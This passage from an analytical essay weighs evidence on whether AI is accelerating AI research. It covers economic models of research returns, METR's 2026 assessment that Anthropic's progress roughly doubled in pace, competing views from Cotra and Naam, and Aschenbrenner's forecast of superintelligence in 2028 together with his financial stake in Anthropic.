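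It is also unclear what A should measure. Existing estimates of r use training efficiency, but more efficient training produces better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that quality and number are interchangeable, though they call this assumption questionable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two separately. In its model, better technology increases the research done per chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The paper leaves experiment compute to future work.

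Estimates of r could be too low for several reasons. Gains in researchers' ability might be worth more than the same gains in headcount. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training. Ho and Whitfill suspect that research effort has grown more slowly in universities than at AI companies. If so, counting academic work would raise an estimate based on the companies alone.

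Economists developed the formula for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows a million-fold. The formula puts no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, but Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many Alec Radfords couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments.

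### The time between rounds

Extending the 17-month calculation by about two months leads to this problem. Each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would take only about 19 months in total, and software would then be infinitely good.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) explains that such models leave out the generation time, which is how long each round of building an AI and putting it to work on AI research takes. If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, only a finite number fit into a year, so progress stays finite no matter how much each round adds. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the generation time could shrink to nearly zero. On a path he finds plausible, growth accelerates while AI shortens the rounds, settles at a fast exponential rate once they can't get any shorter, and eventually levels off.

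Training time is an obvious limit. Chan and colleagues report that the largest runs can take three months or more. Aschenbrenner suggests doing only a handful of big runs during the explosion, each with several OOMs of improvements saved up, or giving up one of the five OOMs to finish a run in days. He doesn't mention that under the first option, with only a handful of new models in a year, gains in the AI researchers' intelligence can build on each other only a handful of times. Most of the feedback would have to come from running existing models more efficiently or improving them after their main training.

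Still, Aschenbrenner's argument requires five orders of magnitude of progress, not unlimited progress. Ord stresses that a constant tenfold speed-up would be dangerous enough, because each year would bring as much progress as humans would make in a decade.

### A large one-time boost

Aschenbrenner argues that even if r is below 1 and the loop can't sustain itself, a million-fold increase in research effort might bring many OOMs of progress before the pace drops back. He compares this to a country raising its spending on science from 1% to 20% of GDP. Growth would eventually return to its old rate, but only after decades of faster growth.

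The formula gives a rough idea of the size of this boost. Multiplying research input by M lets software improve by a factor of M^r before progress slows to its original pace. How much a million times the labor raises research input depends on the elasticity of substitution. With equal weights, a fixed stock of chips and Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, the results are:

| Elasticity | Increase in research input | One-time software gain |
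|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 0.4 to 0.6 OOMs |
| 0.8 | 14 times | 1.4 to 2.2 OOMs |
| 1 | 1,000 times | 3.6 to 5.7 OOMs |

These figures leave out the extra researchers that better software would make possible and don't show how long the gains would take. At an elasticity of 1, the boost could reach Aschenbrenner's five OOMs even without a self-sustaining loop. At 0.5, it amounts to about one ordinary year of algorithmic progress.

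## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

Economic models do not settle the size of the speed-up, but part of Aschenbrenner's forecast can now be checked. On his slower timetable, AI should by now be making research 1.5 to 2 times faster.

By December 2026, estimates of the speed-up ranged from a few percent to more than tenfold, partly because they measure different things. Someone who codes twice as fast with AI speeds up their research by less than that, because research also involves choosing experiments, waiting for them and interpreting the results. Algorithmic progress speeds up less still, because it depends on computing power for experiments as well as on people. Growth in capability speeds up least, because part of it comes from bigger computers. Aschenbrenner's figure of 1.5 to 2 times refers to work, while his figures for the later stages refer to progress.

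### Coding and research speed

In an early 2025 experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI. METR (2026) tried again with newer tools and thought it likely that AI now made developers faster, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much faster. It had cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

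The newer study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group. METR suspects this is too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to risk having to work without it. Kokotajlo's own estimate for coding is about 2 times.

In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees gave a higher figure, about 4 times on average. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a Redwood Research post about Anthropic's Mythos model, explains that such a gain would make AI as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely.

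Estimates based on the amount of code written are higher still. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that the increase still implies researchers are more than twice as productive. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025.

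### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on capability is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes it. Over eleven weeks, a small METR team held about 15 interviews at Anthropic and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens.

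METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

That interval understates the uncertainty. Other ways of analyzing the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, but it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

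The data can also be read as a single jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the scores of released models alone could fit a one-time gain from Mythos with no change in the underlying pace, but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos fits quite well if the pace afterward is also 1.63 times as fast as before. Much of the acceleration therefore remains even under this reading.

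A more serious limitation is that the index covers only well-specified tasks. METR is unsure how well it reflects ability in messier work, such as deciding which research is worth doing. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to their maximum scores. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later update on public models, warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

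Anthropic's own estimates are similar to METR's. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

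### Is AI the cause?

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, the pace, now 1.9 times the old one, would be about 1.2 times without AI's help.

Only part of the reasoning behind this figure is public. METR is confident that training compute didn't grow fast enough to explain the acceleration (see also Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. The researchers it interviewed said AI couldn't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though they saw early signs that it might soon.

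Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, the quantity Aschenbrenner's argument is about. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. So outsiders can examine the benchmark trend, but they have to trust METR's judgment on the 80%.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for why Anthropic's pace of progress doubled in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have got the benefit from large-scale reasoning training that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's pace also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. AI agents weren't yet good enough to explain that speedup.

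This explanation fits the public data well. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability across the industry, and also attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. The explanation might also account for why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers are included, since some of them sped up before October 2025. Anthropic's faster pace has lasted a year, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because OpenAI's lasted too. METR's view should be taken seriously because it saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but the public can't check how METR ruled out this alternative.

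### Will the speed-up compound?

If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026). She points out that effective compute also grows through bigger computers. If that growth doesn't speed up, algorithmic progress must be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. She uses 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

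Algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute as well as labor. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally and each can partly replace the other, so the pace of progress rises with the square root of labor. Researchers would then have to work 4 to 9 times as fast to make algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast.

Here are the same steps with Aschenbrenner's assumption that hardware and algorithms each add 0.5 OOMs a year:

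| Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Speed-up of overall progress | Speed-up of researchers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 4 times |
| 3 times | 2 times | 9 times |
| 5 times | 3 times | 25 times |
| 10 times | 5.5 times | 100 times |

The table doesn't account for new ideas getting harder to find, which means researchers must keep getting faster just to maintain the new pace of progress. Allowing for this, Cotra estimates their current speed-up at around 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

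Her strongest reason to expect further acceleration is that better models speed up researchers, who then produce even better models sooner. Extrapolating from this, which she calls naive, leads to superintelligence within a year. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details.

A tenfold speed-up is hard to reconcile with the other evidence on researchers, even though AI has improved since METR's coding experiments and Anthropic's April survey. If the estimate is wrong, then either AI did not cause most of the doubling or labor and experiments do not combine the way Cotra assumes. But if she is right, computing power limits research less than the most pessimistic models imply.

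The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress, but no sudden explosion. His best argument is that AI companies have needed exponentially more resources to keep the same pace, so better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown.

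Naam also argued in September, before METR's assessment, that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's estimate weakens that point, although a doubling isn't runaway acceleration. The estimate doesn't refute his main argument, because a large one-time speedup of the workforce can raise the pace of research without starting a self-sustaining loop.

Cotra also accepts that ideas get harder to find, so Cotra and Naam disagree about whether AI's help will grow faster than the difficulty. The next year should provide some evidence. Naam's view will look better if Anthropic's capabilities keep growing at about twice the old rate while its researchers get much faster. Cotra's view will look better if growth climbs well above that rate without a faster increase in computing power.

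### Aschenbrenner's forecast in November 2026

Aschenbrenner expects the acceleration to continue. In a letter sent to his hedge fund's investors on November 24, 2026, he predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*, The Next Web).

The Tencent journalist 晓静 (2026) gives a fuller account of his reasoning in *爆仓的"AI股神"写了一封167页的长信*. Aschenbrenner thinks algorithmic progress is already 2 to 3 times as fast as it used to be, and overall progress 1.5 to 2 times. These ranges are the same as those in the first two rows of the table, but they don't independently support METR's estimate because he relies on it.

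He expects 2027 to bring about three years of progress at the 2024 pace, with a range of two to six. He expects AI to automate around 95% of model development at Anthropic by November 2027. From 2028, he thinks AI will also speed up the physical side by designing chips and helping to build factories and data centers.

This is close to what he wrote in 2024. His slower timetable had more than 90% of research automated in 2027–28, with progress at least 3 times as fast. Under his assumption about hardware and algorithms, making three years of overall progress in 2027 would require algorithmic progress to be five times as fast. The tenfold speed-up in his original one-year forecast would give 5.5 years of overall progress, near the top of his new range. Superintelligence in 2028 also fits his original dates.

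If METR is right about the pace of progress and its cause, AI has sped up research slightly ahead of the slower timetable. Aschenbrenner expected AI to make *work* 1.5 to 2 times faster at this stage, whereas METR's figures suggest that overall progress has sped up by about that much. But METR assessed only one company, so its figures don't show whether the rest of the industry is moving as fast.

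Aschenbrenner supports the forecast with figures on how much AI companies use their own models. At Anthropic, agents do 19 hours of work for every hour that a human researcher does. At OpenAI, agents did 0.7 days of work per human workday in May 2025 and now do about 8. But an hour of an agent's work may be worth much less than an hour of a researcher's, so these ratios are a poor measure of the speed-up.

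Aschenbrenner acknowledges in the letter that researchers who write 50 times as much code may run only about twice as many experiments, because computing power is scarce and some decisions still need people. He thinks these limits will slow the acceleration without stopping it. For algorithms to improve five times as fast in 2027, researchers would have to run far more than twice as many experiments or learn much more from each one.

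He also has a larger financial stake in the answer than he did in 2024. Anthropic, the company with the strongest evidence of acceleration, is his fund's largest private investment. By his account, the fund first invested in early 2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion, and the investment had risen about 14.8-fold at the price set for its stock market listing.
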